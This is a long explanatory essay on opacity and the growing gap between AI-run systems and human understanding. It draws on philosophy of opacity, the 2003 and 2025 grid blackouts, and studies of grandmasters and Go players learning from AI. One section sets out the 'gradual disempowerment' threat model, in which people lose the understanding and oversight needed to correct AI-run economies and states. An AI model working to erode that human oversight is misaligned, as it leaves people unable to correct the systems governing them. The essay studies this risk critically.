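# The widening gap between AI-run systems and human comprehension

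## What it means to understand a system, and why people fail to

A printed table of solar eclipses gives the date and hour of the next one. Anyone who has seen a few of its predictions come true has good reason to believe it, and so knows that an eclipse is coming without knowing why. An astronomer can explain that the Moon will pass between the Earth and the Sun, and that the tilt of the Moon's orbit keeps this from happening every month. The astronomer can also tell that an entry dated at half moon must be a misprint. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, the philosopher Stephen Grimm also uses an eclipse to ask what a person gains by going from knowing that something is so to understanding why. One answer, which goes back at least to Aristotle, is knowledge of the cause.

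AI systems now put many people in the position of the reader with the table. These systems produce proofs, weather forecasts, chip designs, software, trades and draft laws, often faster than anyone can study them and sometimes in a form that nobody can explain. Many of the results are right. A claim that has passed the accepted checks is a verified finding, even if nobody can say why it holds (in mathematics, a computer can do the checking too). It becomes an understood finding only when members of some human community can also explain, defend and contest it. Verified findings can accumulate much faster than understood ones.

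Understanding here means the ability to explain why something holds or works, predict what it will do in new conditions, and contest claims about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone has this ability. According to the psychologist Frank Keil, whose work the entry reports, people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how the pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly wrong.

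Whether "we" understand something depends on who "we" are. A patient who takes a drug for type 2 diabetes may know, on her doctor's word, that it lowers her blood sugar, without knowing how. Her doctor understands more, but no single doctor, chemist or statistician could defend every step from the molecule to the trial to the prescription. The experts as a group can, if each step has someone who can defend it and the others are competent to question that person. A whole society understands the drug only in a weaker sense: the people who take it can reach somebody in that group, raise an objection, and have the answer make a difference. Most members of any modern society understand very little of what they rely on. They live in epistemic dependence, meaning that they hold beliefs on the authority of someone or something whose reasons they cannot check.

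Knowledge passes along such a chain more easily than understanding does. Someone can learn that a train arrives at 4:15 just by being told, but a teacher who explains diabetes cannot be sure her students will understand it as she does. Some philosophers think this contrast is exaggerated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a colleague who turns up late and says "traffic", which seems to be enough for the listener to understand why. But it is enough because the listener already knows how traffic works. A listener without that background has to take the explanation on trust.

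### A refused loan

A system is legible to the extent that the people who depend on it can come to understand it, directly or through experts they can question. Opacity is the lack of legibility, and its remedy depends on its cause. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical training among the people affected, and the nature of machine-learning methods (programs that derive their rules from examples) combined with the scale at which they must work. She was writing about systems that sort and rank, such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring.

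Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because its scoring model gives her 540 points and the bank requires at least 600. She asks why, and the bank replies that the formula is a trade secret. The formula may be simple, perhaps a list of ten facts about an applicant with points for each, which she could add up by hand. She needs the bank to disclose it. If the bank can show that publishing the formula would help fraudsters, a regulator or an auditor could read it in her place.

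If the bank ended the secrecy by publishing the program, the past loans behind it and the statistical method, she would be no better off, because she cannot read code. A statistician could read it for her in an afternoon, so the remedy is training or, more realistically, access to a trained person who does not work for the bank.

When even a statistician cannot explain a score, the remaining obstacle is complexity. A points list for ten yes-or-no facts holds ten numbers. If the weight of each fact may depend on all the others, there are 1,024 possible combinations to account for, and with thirty facts there are more than a billion. A machine-learning model fits a pattern across all of them. Its builders can recompute the woman's 540 exactly and still be unable to explain what about her produced it in terms that she or a judge could dispute. Publishing the model does not help at this point,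 and training people further helps little. A simpler model might help, though it may be less accurate, and so might research that explains how the complex one works. If neither is available, the bank can check whether people with 540 points default more often. If they do, that is a reason to trust the score, but it does not answer her question.

In practice, these causes often occur together, and a bank has some motive to blur the difference between them. Saying that a model is too complex to explain sounds more respectable than refusing to explain it, and outsiders can't tell which is true until one of them has seen the model. So disclosure usually has to come first, even where it isn't enough to make the model understandable.

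### Processes that no group can follow

Burrell's article does not define opacity itself, as the philosopher Eric Schliesser complains in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*. He takes her point about machine learning to be a variant of an older idea from the philosophy of computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines a weaker and a stronger form of that idea. A process is epistemically opaque to a knower X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process, roughly those that bear on whether its result deserves belief. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. The weaker form can be temporary, since the applicant may later learn the bank's secret formula, but essential opacity lasts as long as X's nature stays the same.

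Humphreys thought most processes in computational science were essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. He distinguished this from ordinary division of labour. In the case of the diabetes drug, no one person understands the whole, but every step has someone who can answer for it, while parts of a large simulation have no such person. He used the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the resulting problem of how people are to understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

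Not everyone blames human limits for the failure to understand a system. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* attributes the opacity of simulations to developers who neglect good software engineering. If so, the remedy is better-maintained code. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from human shortcomings. The engineering explanation seems more plausible for a simulation that programmers wrote line by line than for a trained model, whose millions of numbers no programmer chose.

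*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) finds the definition too narrow, and a passage that Humphreys himself quotes suggests that there is more to understanding than following the steps. The physicist Steven Weinberg imagined a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner could inspect every step in "a mountain of computer tape" but would have no way to find the turbulence or the temperature in it. A heating engineer can predict very well what water will do at a given temperature without following a single molecule. So a system that nobody can trace step by step may still be understandable at a coarser level, if somebody finds the right concepts for it. Researchers have to find out case by case whether such concepts exist for a given AI system.

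People who must act also need to understand a system in time. In his version of the definition, Schliesser (2026, *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*) calls a process opaque when the decision-maker or responsible person cannot survey its steps in a timely manner. An explanation that takes researchers two years improves understanding, but it doesn't help an official who has to decide this afternoon.

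### Who reads whom

The political scientist James C. Scott gave the word "legibility" its political sense, using it for how well a state can know its people and territory. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes the premodern state as "partially blind" because it knew little about its subjects' wealth, their land, or even who they were. His later essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) gives an example from Connecticut. People in Durham call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Each name gives local people the information they most need. An ambulance dispatcher cannot use either name, because several neighbouring towns also have a Durham Road, so the road is Route 77 on state maps. Permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers similarly made people and property legible to the state.

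States often made things legible by changing them. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony began by counting timber, then replanted the forest to make it easy to count, with trees of a single species and age in straight rows. For nearly a century, yields were steady and costs were low. Then the new trees exhausted the soil that the old forest had built up, and growth declined steeply.

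AI systems reverse the positions in Scott's story, where the villagers understand their own roads and the official is the outsider. Now the outsider is the woman refused a loan, who is trying to understand a bank that has already assessed her. Much of Scott's account still applies. An outsider who needs a local guide can't independently check what he says and is liable to be manipulated by him, which is roughly the position of a borrower whose only explanation comes from the lender. Local elites kept their communities obscure on purpose to hold off intrusions from above, much as firms now keep their formulas secret. The forest is also a warning to anyone who would force complex systems to be simple, because the simplification may remove something that mattered, and the loss may take decades to show. But the borrower lacks the power of Scott's official, whose state could rename the roads.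 She can demand nothing of a bank unless the law or an expert supports her.

### Systems that needed people

The rulers Scott describes needed to read their subjects because they depended on them for taxes and soldiers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because of this kind of dependence. People steer these systems openly by voting, buying, striking and boycotting, and the systems have also needed human labour and thought to run, which gave them an incentive to keep people fed, educated and more or less willing. Wages have made up around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has to care whether they prosper, and an army of human soldiers can refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue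 depend less on their citizens, so they can listen to them less.

The argument is that if AI systems come to do most of the work, that incentive will disappear and the open forms of steering will weaken too. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or deceiving anyone. Firms and governments that keep people in charge would fall behind those that don't, and people would gradually lose influence through steps that each seemed sensible.

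The paper describes several ways people could lose their understanding of the systems that govern their lives. Markets might move too quickly for human participants, and an AI-driven economy might become too complex for people to make informed decisions or regulate it effectively. Laws drafted and interpreted by AI systems might suit machines better than human readers, and citizens might need AI help to navigate them. Officials can be made to answer questions, but an AI-run bureaucracy might be too complex for people to review meaningfully, and any review might depend on yet more AI.

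Systems are harder to correct when people do not understand them. To repair an institution on purpose, people have to notice that something is going wrong, trace it to a cause, and predict what a change would do, all of which fall under the definition of understanding above. *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which officials find they do not understand the AI systems running key services well enough to change what those systems do. Kulveit and colleagues add that gradual disempowerment may cause harms that people cannot easily recognise in advance, so the usual ways of changing course may fail.

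Nearly all of this argument is about what could happen. The paper offers a mechanism and some historical parallels but does not measure whether institutions are slipping out of human control, and 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the scenarios are. People can also correct some problems without understanding them. Voters can remove a government because prices rose without knowing what causes inflation, and customers can leave a bank. These blunt methods work as long as people can tell good results from bad and have an alternative. Fixing a specific fault requires more understanding. Advanced AI may help people through such problems, as is commonly argued, but they would then be trusting one system they cannot check to report on another.

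### Two ways for the gap to widen

The gap between what systems do and what people understand can grow because the systems become more complex. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to run too fast and at too large a scale for people to oversee closely. The gap can also grow while the systems stay the same, because fewer people help run them. Suppose the bank keeps its scoring model unchanged for twenty years while retiring every loan officer who could judge an application by hand. The model is no harder to understand than before, but nobody is left who would notice an unreasonable score.

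The paper calls an early form of this "anticipatory disinvestment". Once a task looks likely to be automated, firms and individuals stop investing in the human skill, which makes automation more necessary when it comes. Participation also matters because, according to some philosophers, people can come to understand a thing by handling it, trying what it allows and seeing how its parts connect. People who no longer handle a system lose that way of learning, and a well-written manual may not make up for it.

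No accepted measure of the gap exists. Kulveit and colleagues treat the metrics as work still to be done, and observe that many of these systems have no outside reference point to measure against. They suggest that the complexity of legislation could serve as a proxy for how well people can comprehend it. They also propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount of money those systems spend unsupervised, and the part they play in legal processes and policy. All of these proxies are loose. The length of a statute, for example, is a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. The other proxies mostly measure how much AI systems participate, and a count of automated decisions doesn't show whether anybody understood them.

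A more direct test, following the definition, would be to change one input, ask the people responsible for the system what it will now do, and see whether they are right. Asking them whether they understand the system would be easier, but Keil's helicopter example suggests that they would overestimate their understanding.

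## The blackouts of 2003 and 2025: complex systems without AI

Electricity grid operators routinely run a test of this kind on computers. They take a model of the grid in its current state, remove one line or generator, and check whether the rest could carry the load. In 2003, North American rules required a grid to be able to survive the loss of any one major element. If it could not, the operators had 30 minutes to restore that ability. Engineers designed every part of the grid, and the physics is old and well tested, so if people fully understand any very large machine, it should be the grid.

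On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost power. The fullest account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The trouble started in northern Ohio, on the grid of the utility FirstEnergy.

### An afternoon in Ohio

At 12:15 a monitoring program at MISO, the regional body that oversaw the reliability of FirstEnergy's grid, stopped giving usable results. The program combined measurements into one consistent picture of the grid, which MISO needed to test what the loss of a line would do. An analyst traced the problem to an out-of-service line that the model still counted as working. While fixing it, he switched off the timer that ran the program every five minutes, then forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. By the time his colleagues noticed, at about 14:40, another line had gone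 out without the model registering it. The program was not fully working again until 16:04.

FirstEnergy lost a generating unit at 13:31. Its operators were already phoning power plants for help with low voltage, but they considered it an ordinary hot day. They did not test what a further loss would do, and the company did not routinely run such tests.

Shortly after 14:14 the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled. Alarms stopped arriving, and the company had no separate warning for a failure of the alarm system. Unprocessed data piled up until the server running the software failed at 14:41. A backup server automatically took over the stalled program and failed thirteen minutes later. The servers paged the company's IT staff, who restarted the first one at 15:08, checked that every process was running, and believed they had solved the problem, but the alarms were still frozen.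 The IT staff did not check with the control room, where nobody yet knew that the alarms had stopped.

Operators who know that their alarms are off can page through the screens by hand, but FirstEnergy's operators did not know, and they took the silence to mean that the grid was fine. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned about a line the two companies shared, which had briefly gone out. FirstEnergy had no record of it. AEP phoned again at 15:19 and got the same answer. FirstEnergy had lost a different major line at 15:05. MISO learned of that loss only in the evening, and the task force found no record that anyone at FirstEnergy knew of it before the blackout.

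A second major line failed at 15:32, and the shared line went out for good at 15:41. All three lines had touched trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. None was carrying more than its emergency rating, and the first was at only 44% of it. A tree-trimming crew saw the second line touch a tree and reported it, but named a different line, which the control room could see was still carrying power.

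Power plants were now calling as well. One operator concluded that the fault must lie in local distribution or be "somebody else's problem". At 15:42 a colleague told the IT staff that nothing on the computers seemed to be updating, the first evidence that anyone in the control room suspected the computers. As late as 15:56, when a regional coordinator warned of an overload on another FirstEnergy line, the operators thought AEP must have lost something big. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the industry's reliability council, NERC, held the operators partly responsible because they went about an hour and a half without a new alarm before they began to suspect the alarm system.

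Yet FirstEnergy's computers kept sending correct readings to AEP and MISO the whole time. MISO's screens showed the first line's failure as a change in the status of circuit breakers, and its operators would have had to look up which line those breakers belonged to. Inside FirstEnergy, operators with different duties worked across a hall from each other and kept separate handwritten logs.

At 16:05:57 the overloaded Sammis-Star line went out, although no tree had touched it. Its protective relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a fault, measured low voltage and very high current. A distant short circuit produces the same readings, so the relay disconnected the line as designed. Relays on other lines then did the same, and by 16:13 more than 508 generating units had stopped. No human action could stop the cascade once it had started, but the investigators calculated that cutting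 off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star failed could have averted the blackout.

### Finding the software fault

Investigators soon traced the start of the blackout to the lines and the trees, but they took longer to explain the alarm failure. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), about half a dozen people at GE Energy, which made the software, went through roughly a million lines of code with help from FirstEnergy and outside consultants. They found a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes happen to act in a particular order. Both had gained permission to write to the same data structure at the same moment, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

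This could happen only within a window of milliseconds. To reproduce the crash in their laboratory, the engineers had to add delays to the software while feeding it alarms. GE said the search took about eight weeks. According to the press report *Software bug blamed for blackout alarm failure*, a FirstEnergy spokesman dated the finding to late October, which would make the search ten weeks or longer. In November, members of the task force still said they did not know whether the software was at fault.

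A GE manager told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours without this error appearing, and he doubted more testing would have caught it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, instead blamed the industry for ignoring a large body of research on building reliable software. Engineers could still find the fault because people had written the code and others could read it.

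The task force also found no evidence that the blackout involved an internet worm that had begun spreading three days earlier, or al-Qaeda, which claimed responsibility. When the report went to press, the investigators' simulation had reached 16:10:40. For anything later they offered their best hypotheses, which they said might never be possible to prove completely. Some recorders had taken a reading only every two seconds and so missed the fastest swings. The investigators also could not establish when or why FirstEnergy began using a higher limit for Sammis-Star than its neighbours did (1,310 megavolt-amperes in an emergency, against 1,076).

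### Ninety seconds in Spain

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed completely. According to the trade site Digital Substation, the first generators disconnected at 12:32 and the cascade lasted about 90 seconds. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

Voltages rose in Spain, whereas they had sagged in Ohio. Generators disconnect automatically to protect themselves when the voltage gets too high, and losing them can push the voltage up further for those that remain. Engineers knew that high voltage was dangerous, but according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a page by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, no earlier blackout on the continental grid had involved such a cascade of disconnections with rising voltage.

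ENTSO-E's expert panel took a little over five months to publish the sequence of events and almost eleven to publish the causes. The grid operators' records were not enough, so the panel also drew on data from power plants, large users and local distribution companies (ENTSO-E, *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2025). The final report, summarised in ENTSO-E (2026), attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, differences in how voltage was regulated, and generators that cut their output quickly or disconnected.

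The political argument had started long before that. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy and its plan to phase out nuclear power, which Spain's government and some experts rejected. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). A better reconstruction would not necessarily settle the argument, because people who agree on the exact timing of every disconnection can still disagree about whether to blame the mix of power plants or the rules for running them.

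The panel stated in its first report that it was not allocating liability to anyone, a passage quoted in WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E ‘Factual Report’ on ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’*. Many of the panel's members came from grid operators, so a sceptic might worry that they were judging one of their own. The panel's chairs came from two operators that the blackout had not affected, which partly addresses that worry.

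### Were these accidents bound to happen?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He meant systems that are interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see at the time. These systems are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. An accident may combine small, familiar failures in a new way. Safety devices do not necessarily help, because they can also interact with other parts.

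Some of what happened in Ohio that afternoon fits this very well. The backup server was a safety device, and it inherited the fault it was meant to guard against. The trees had nothing to do with the alarm software, but the loss of the alarms hid the loss of the lines, and MISO's forgotten timer removed another chance to notice. But only the last stage of the blackout was tightly coupled. An hour passed between the loss of the first line and the loss of Sammis-Star, and the grid stabilized after each failure during that hour. People would have had time to act if they had known what was happening.

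The early causes were also rather dull. Alison Silverstein, who drafted much of the task force's report, drew the lesson that reliability means "taking care of the basics every single day", according to The Electricity Forum's *In Big Blackout, Hindsight Is Not 20/20*. Perrow could reply that preventing this blackout would not have prevented the next one, which would have come from some other combination. That may be true, but it is hard to test, since almost any accident looks like an unlucky combination afterwards. The Iberian blackout suits him better. The panel found no single cause, the pattern was new to Europe, and nobody can diagnose a novel failure in 90 seconds. (Trading algorithms can also interact to produce failures that none of them would cause alone.)

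In *Overcomplicated* (2016), the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman argued more broadly that technology had already become too complex for anyone to fully understand, because people keep adding to old systems, connecting them, and writing in exceptions for special cases. FirstEnergy's control software had been in service since 1995, had its last major update in 1998, and ran to about four million lines of code. One program the industry used to track power flows across the eastern grid represented more than 6,000 generators and 55,000 lines and transformers. No one could understand all of that at once, and the fatal error was a special case no one had anticipated.

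Arbesman's claim about the whole is hard to dispute, but full comprehension is a very demanding standard, and the investigators did not need to meet it. GE's engineers had to understand one alarm routine, and foresters had to recognise a burnt tree. Together they could explain the blackout, much as the experts behind a diabetes drug can together explain the drug.

### Zips, can openers and control rooms

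In 2002 Frank Keil, of the helicopter example, and his colleague Leonid Rozenblit measured how far people overrate their understanding of everyday devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. For four of these they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Finally they rated themselves again.

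Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. People overestimated themselves less when the subject was facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so the effect seems to be related to mechanisms in particular, rather than a tendency of any hard question to lower people's confidence. Later researchers also found the effect in children and expert adults.

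*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses a possible reason, which is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. FirstEnergy's staff were divided in a similar way. The operators knew how to use the alarm system, and the IT staff would have known that losing both servers meant losing the alarms, but the task force found no sign that the IT staff told the operators. The experiments cannot show that overconfidence caused the blackout, since even an operator who understood the software perfectly would have needed some reason to doubt it that afternoon.

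### What hindsight needed

Nobody understood either grid as a whole beforehand, but in both cases experts could work out most of the causes afterwards. The physics was known, so they could run a model of the grid with one line restored and see what changed. They also had records from many companies, including recorded phone calls in Ohio, and could question the people who had been there about anything the records didn't cover. Most people who lost power could only take the experts' word for the result, as people generally do with technology, but the experts could check each other's work.

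Finding the error took too long to help anyone during the blackout, but it was still worth doing. In the early hours of 15 August, FirstEnergy's staff restarted the whole control system and the alarms came back. Nobody yet knew why they had failed, so FirstEnergy could only have waited for the failure to happen again. Once GE's engineers found the error, they sent a fix to more than 100 utilities around the world, none of which had yet run into the problem.

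## Chess, Go and AI tutors: what people can learn from stronger systems

GE's engineers found the fault in FirstEnergy's alarm software by reading code that other people had written, but nobody wrote down how AlphaZero plays chess. Google DeepMind's program started with only the rules and became stronger than any human by playing against itself, so it has no author who can explain its moves. Board games are still a good test of how much people can learn from such a system, because machines have been beating the best chess players since the 1990s, and a player who has really learned from them should play better without a computer's help.

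### Perfect play without reasons

People can keep only a few things in mind at once. If each chess player has thirty possible moves per turn, looking two moves ahead for each side means considering about 800,000 lines of play. According to *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), people generally plan only a few steps ahead and rely on rules of thumb, such as taking an immediate gain or choosing the familiar option. Experienced chess players also save effort by seeing common groups of pieces as single units. These shortcuts work well in familiar positions but can make players miss a good move that breaks the usual pattern.

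In *Human Window on the World*, the AI researcher Donald Michie (1985) describes a program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented in 1977 for the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. Thompson had no complete set of rules for playing this ending. Instead, he had the machine work out the best move in every possible position, about four million in all, by going backwards from each position to the one before. The program then looked up its moves in the resulting table.

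Like the eclipse table, the endgame table lists correct answers without the reasons for them. Reading all of it would not help, because it contains no shorter principle that summarizes the perfect moves.

Experts have still learned from these tables. The grandmaster John Nunn (1993) lists several uses, including correcting existing endgame theory, analysing endings people have already played, and exploring positions interactively to extend the theory. But a table evaluates only one position at a time, so players must work out any general rules themselves.

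Michie called the range of complexity that people can follow the "human window". He was using the term by 1982, when he discussed intelligibility to the user as a further aim of machine learning, beyond making information more accurate, more plentiful, cheaper or faster (Michie, 1982, *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*). A method can fall outside the window by requiring too much memory or too much calculation. A look-up table requires almost no calculation but far too much memory. Instructions to search every possible continuation would fit on a page, but nobody could carry them out.

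In 1988 Michie set three standards for machine learning, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises. A "weak" system makes better predictions with more data. A "strong" system also puts what it has learned into symbolic form, such as written rules. An "ultra-strong" system presents its rules so well that users understand them and do better than they would by studying the data alone. *Learning to Play* (2026) classes most modern machine learning as weak, including AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

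### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that people lacked and teach them to some of the world's best players. Most of the researchers worked at DeepMind, so they could examine the program's internal workings as well as its moves.

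AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that tries promising lines of play. Each layer of the network turns a position into a list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a chess concept corresponds to a particular weighted sum of those numbers, so that a high total means the concept is strongly present. They call this a strong assumption, although it has worked in many other networks. The method would miss any concept that the network stores differently.

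The researchers first looked for layers of AlphaZero's network that might hold something new. Using 17,184 positions, they compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters and counted how many independent patterns of numbers each set produced. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 and the human games 7,857. The raw positions were about equally varied (728 against 730), so the difference did not come from a wider variety of positions in AlphaZero's games. The researchers then took two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and kept positions where the two chose different best moves, because an idea that AlphaZero acquired late in training seemed more likely to be one that people did not have.

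In each of these positions, the search shows which line of play AlphaZero prefers and which lines it rejects. Write z⁺ₜ for the network's numbers after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for the numbers after t moves of a rejected one. The researchers looked for a list of weights v that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

The condition requires the preferred line to score at least as high as the rejected line at every step. A list of zeros would pass trivially, so in practice the comparison needs some margin. ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights, and keeping it small sets most of them to zero, which gives a simpler concept. For plans meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers also added rejected lines that branched off later in the sequence, to make v less likely to capture noise or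 several ideas at once.

This produced many candidates, some of which were bound to be familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. To find the useful ones, the researchers taught each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with its teacher on the best move in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating that concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. The student learned much more from the concept positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

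The researchers then filtered the remaining concepts for novelty. They tried to reconstruct each one from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns matched it more closely, no matter how many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers didn't tell them which puzzles shared a concept or explain anything in words.

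All four players solved a larger share of the puzzles after studying AlphaZero's play. Together, they solved 13 of 52 before and 24 of 51 afterwards. Out of 12 puzzles, the first player went from 0 to 5, the second from 4 to 7 and the third from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn in front of the king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total. White stands better after this sacrifice because Black's pawn has advanced, and would otherwise be lost. The grandmaster who worked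 on this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four after studying.

The study had only four players, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, which with that average implies a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

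A bigger problem is that no comparison group of grandmasters studied random positions. When the student was a computer, the researchers showed that it learned more from positions illustrating a concept than from random ones. The grandmasters may simply have learned from AlphaZero's solutions to look for strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but argue that champions already look for such moves routinely.

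It is also unclear how far the grandmasters understood what they had learned. They could sometimes predict AlphaZero's choice in a new position, and they could discuss the purpose of individual moves. But Schut and colleagues admit that it is not obvious what the puzzles for a single concept have in common, so nobody could state the general idea in full. The players also had little chance to contest AlphaZero's choices, because a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, and they could not try their own moves on the program to see how it replied. The researchers suggest allowing this in future work.

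The study aimed to help people play better, which is Michie's ultra-strong result, but without the written rules he required of a strong system.

### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had years to learn from superhuman programs. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move it had calculated a human would choose one time in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. A later version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke as saying afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Within months, a successor that had taught itself from the rules alone beat the version Ke had faced by 89 games to 11.

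*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each move, the researchers used KataGo, another superhuman program, to simulate 10,000 patterns of play and compare the chances of winning after the human's move with those after the program's best move. The quality of human decisions changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

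Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before superhuman programs appeared, the first new move in a game scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index, after adjusting for player and stage of the game. Afterwards, these new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which closed most of the gap.

Memorising the programs' moves does not seem to fully explain the professionals' improvement. *Hybrid social learning* notes that human moves have matched those of a self-taught program much more often since 2017, as they would if players were copying. But when Shin and colleagues tested this explanation, they found that the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's first choice had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games no longer match any earlier sequence by move 21. So did replies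 to an opponent who had just departed from the program's best line, where a player who had only memorised sequences would have had none to follow.

These tests make it unlikely that the players only memorised moves, but they do not show that the players could explain their better moves. The players may have developed better intuitions, which would meet only part of the definition of understanding. The study also compares one period with another, so something else that changed around 2016 could explain the improvement.

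*Computers and chess masters* describes two further studies that bear on that doubt. In one, the quality of play stayed roughly level until a free program came out in early 2017. It then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a two-point gain in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more. The other study followed Go players in the Korean army who had no access to such a program. They did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The soldiers could presumably still have heard about AlphaGo's famous games, so working with a program seems to have mattered more than knowing which moves a program had played.

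The reason the gains levelled off is less clear. Players may have reached the limit of Michie's window, or they may have learned the easy lessons first and found that the rest took more time than professionals can spare.

### After the machine has gone

Go professionals can return to the program whenever they like, but Brinkmann and colleagues ran an experiment in which the machines took part only in the first round. They paid 1,155 people to find ten-move paths through networks of links worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the +400 links. People tend to avoid such losses, but a simple learning program found the strategy in under five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks.

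The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were copies of the program. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, watched and copied that player's moves, and then tried new networks. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones.

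Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy. In nine of the fifteen mixed populations, people used it in every generation, even long after the machines had left. The other six learned it but later lost it. In the generation right after the machines, 90% of players chose to learn from a machine because they could see that the machines had scored higher. Four generations later, the mixed populations still earned about 230 points more than the all-human ones.

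Players also had to write down how they approached the task, knowing that the next generation would not read it. In each later generation of the mixed populations, about 30% to 50% of players mentioned accepting losses. The rest included people who had never learned the strategy, and perhaps some who used it without being able to describe it.

Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery can change human practice if it is hard for people to find, easy enough for them to learn and pass on, and clearly better than what they do already. They built their task to meet all three conditions, and the winning strategy fits into one sentence. Thompson's table fails the second condition. They think the same is true of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, whose discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions. The experiment shows that people can retain a discovery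 that meets the three conditions, but not how many of AI systems' discoveries meet them.

### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

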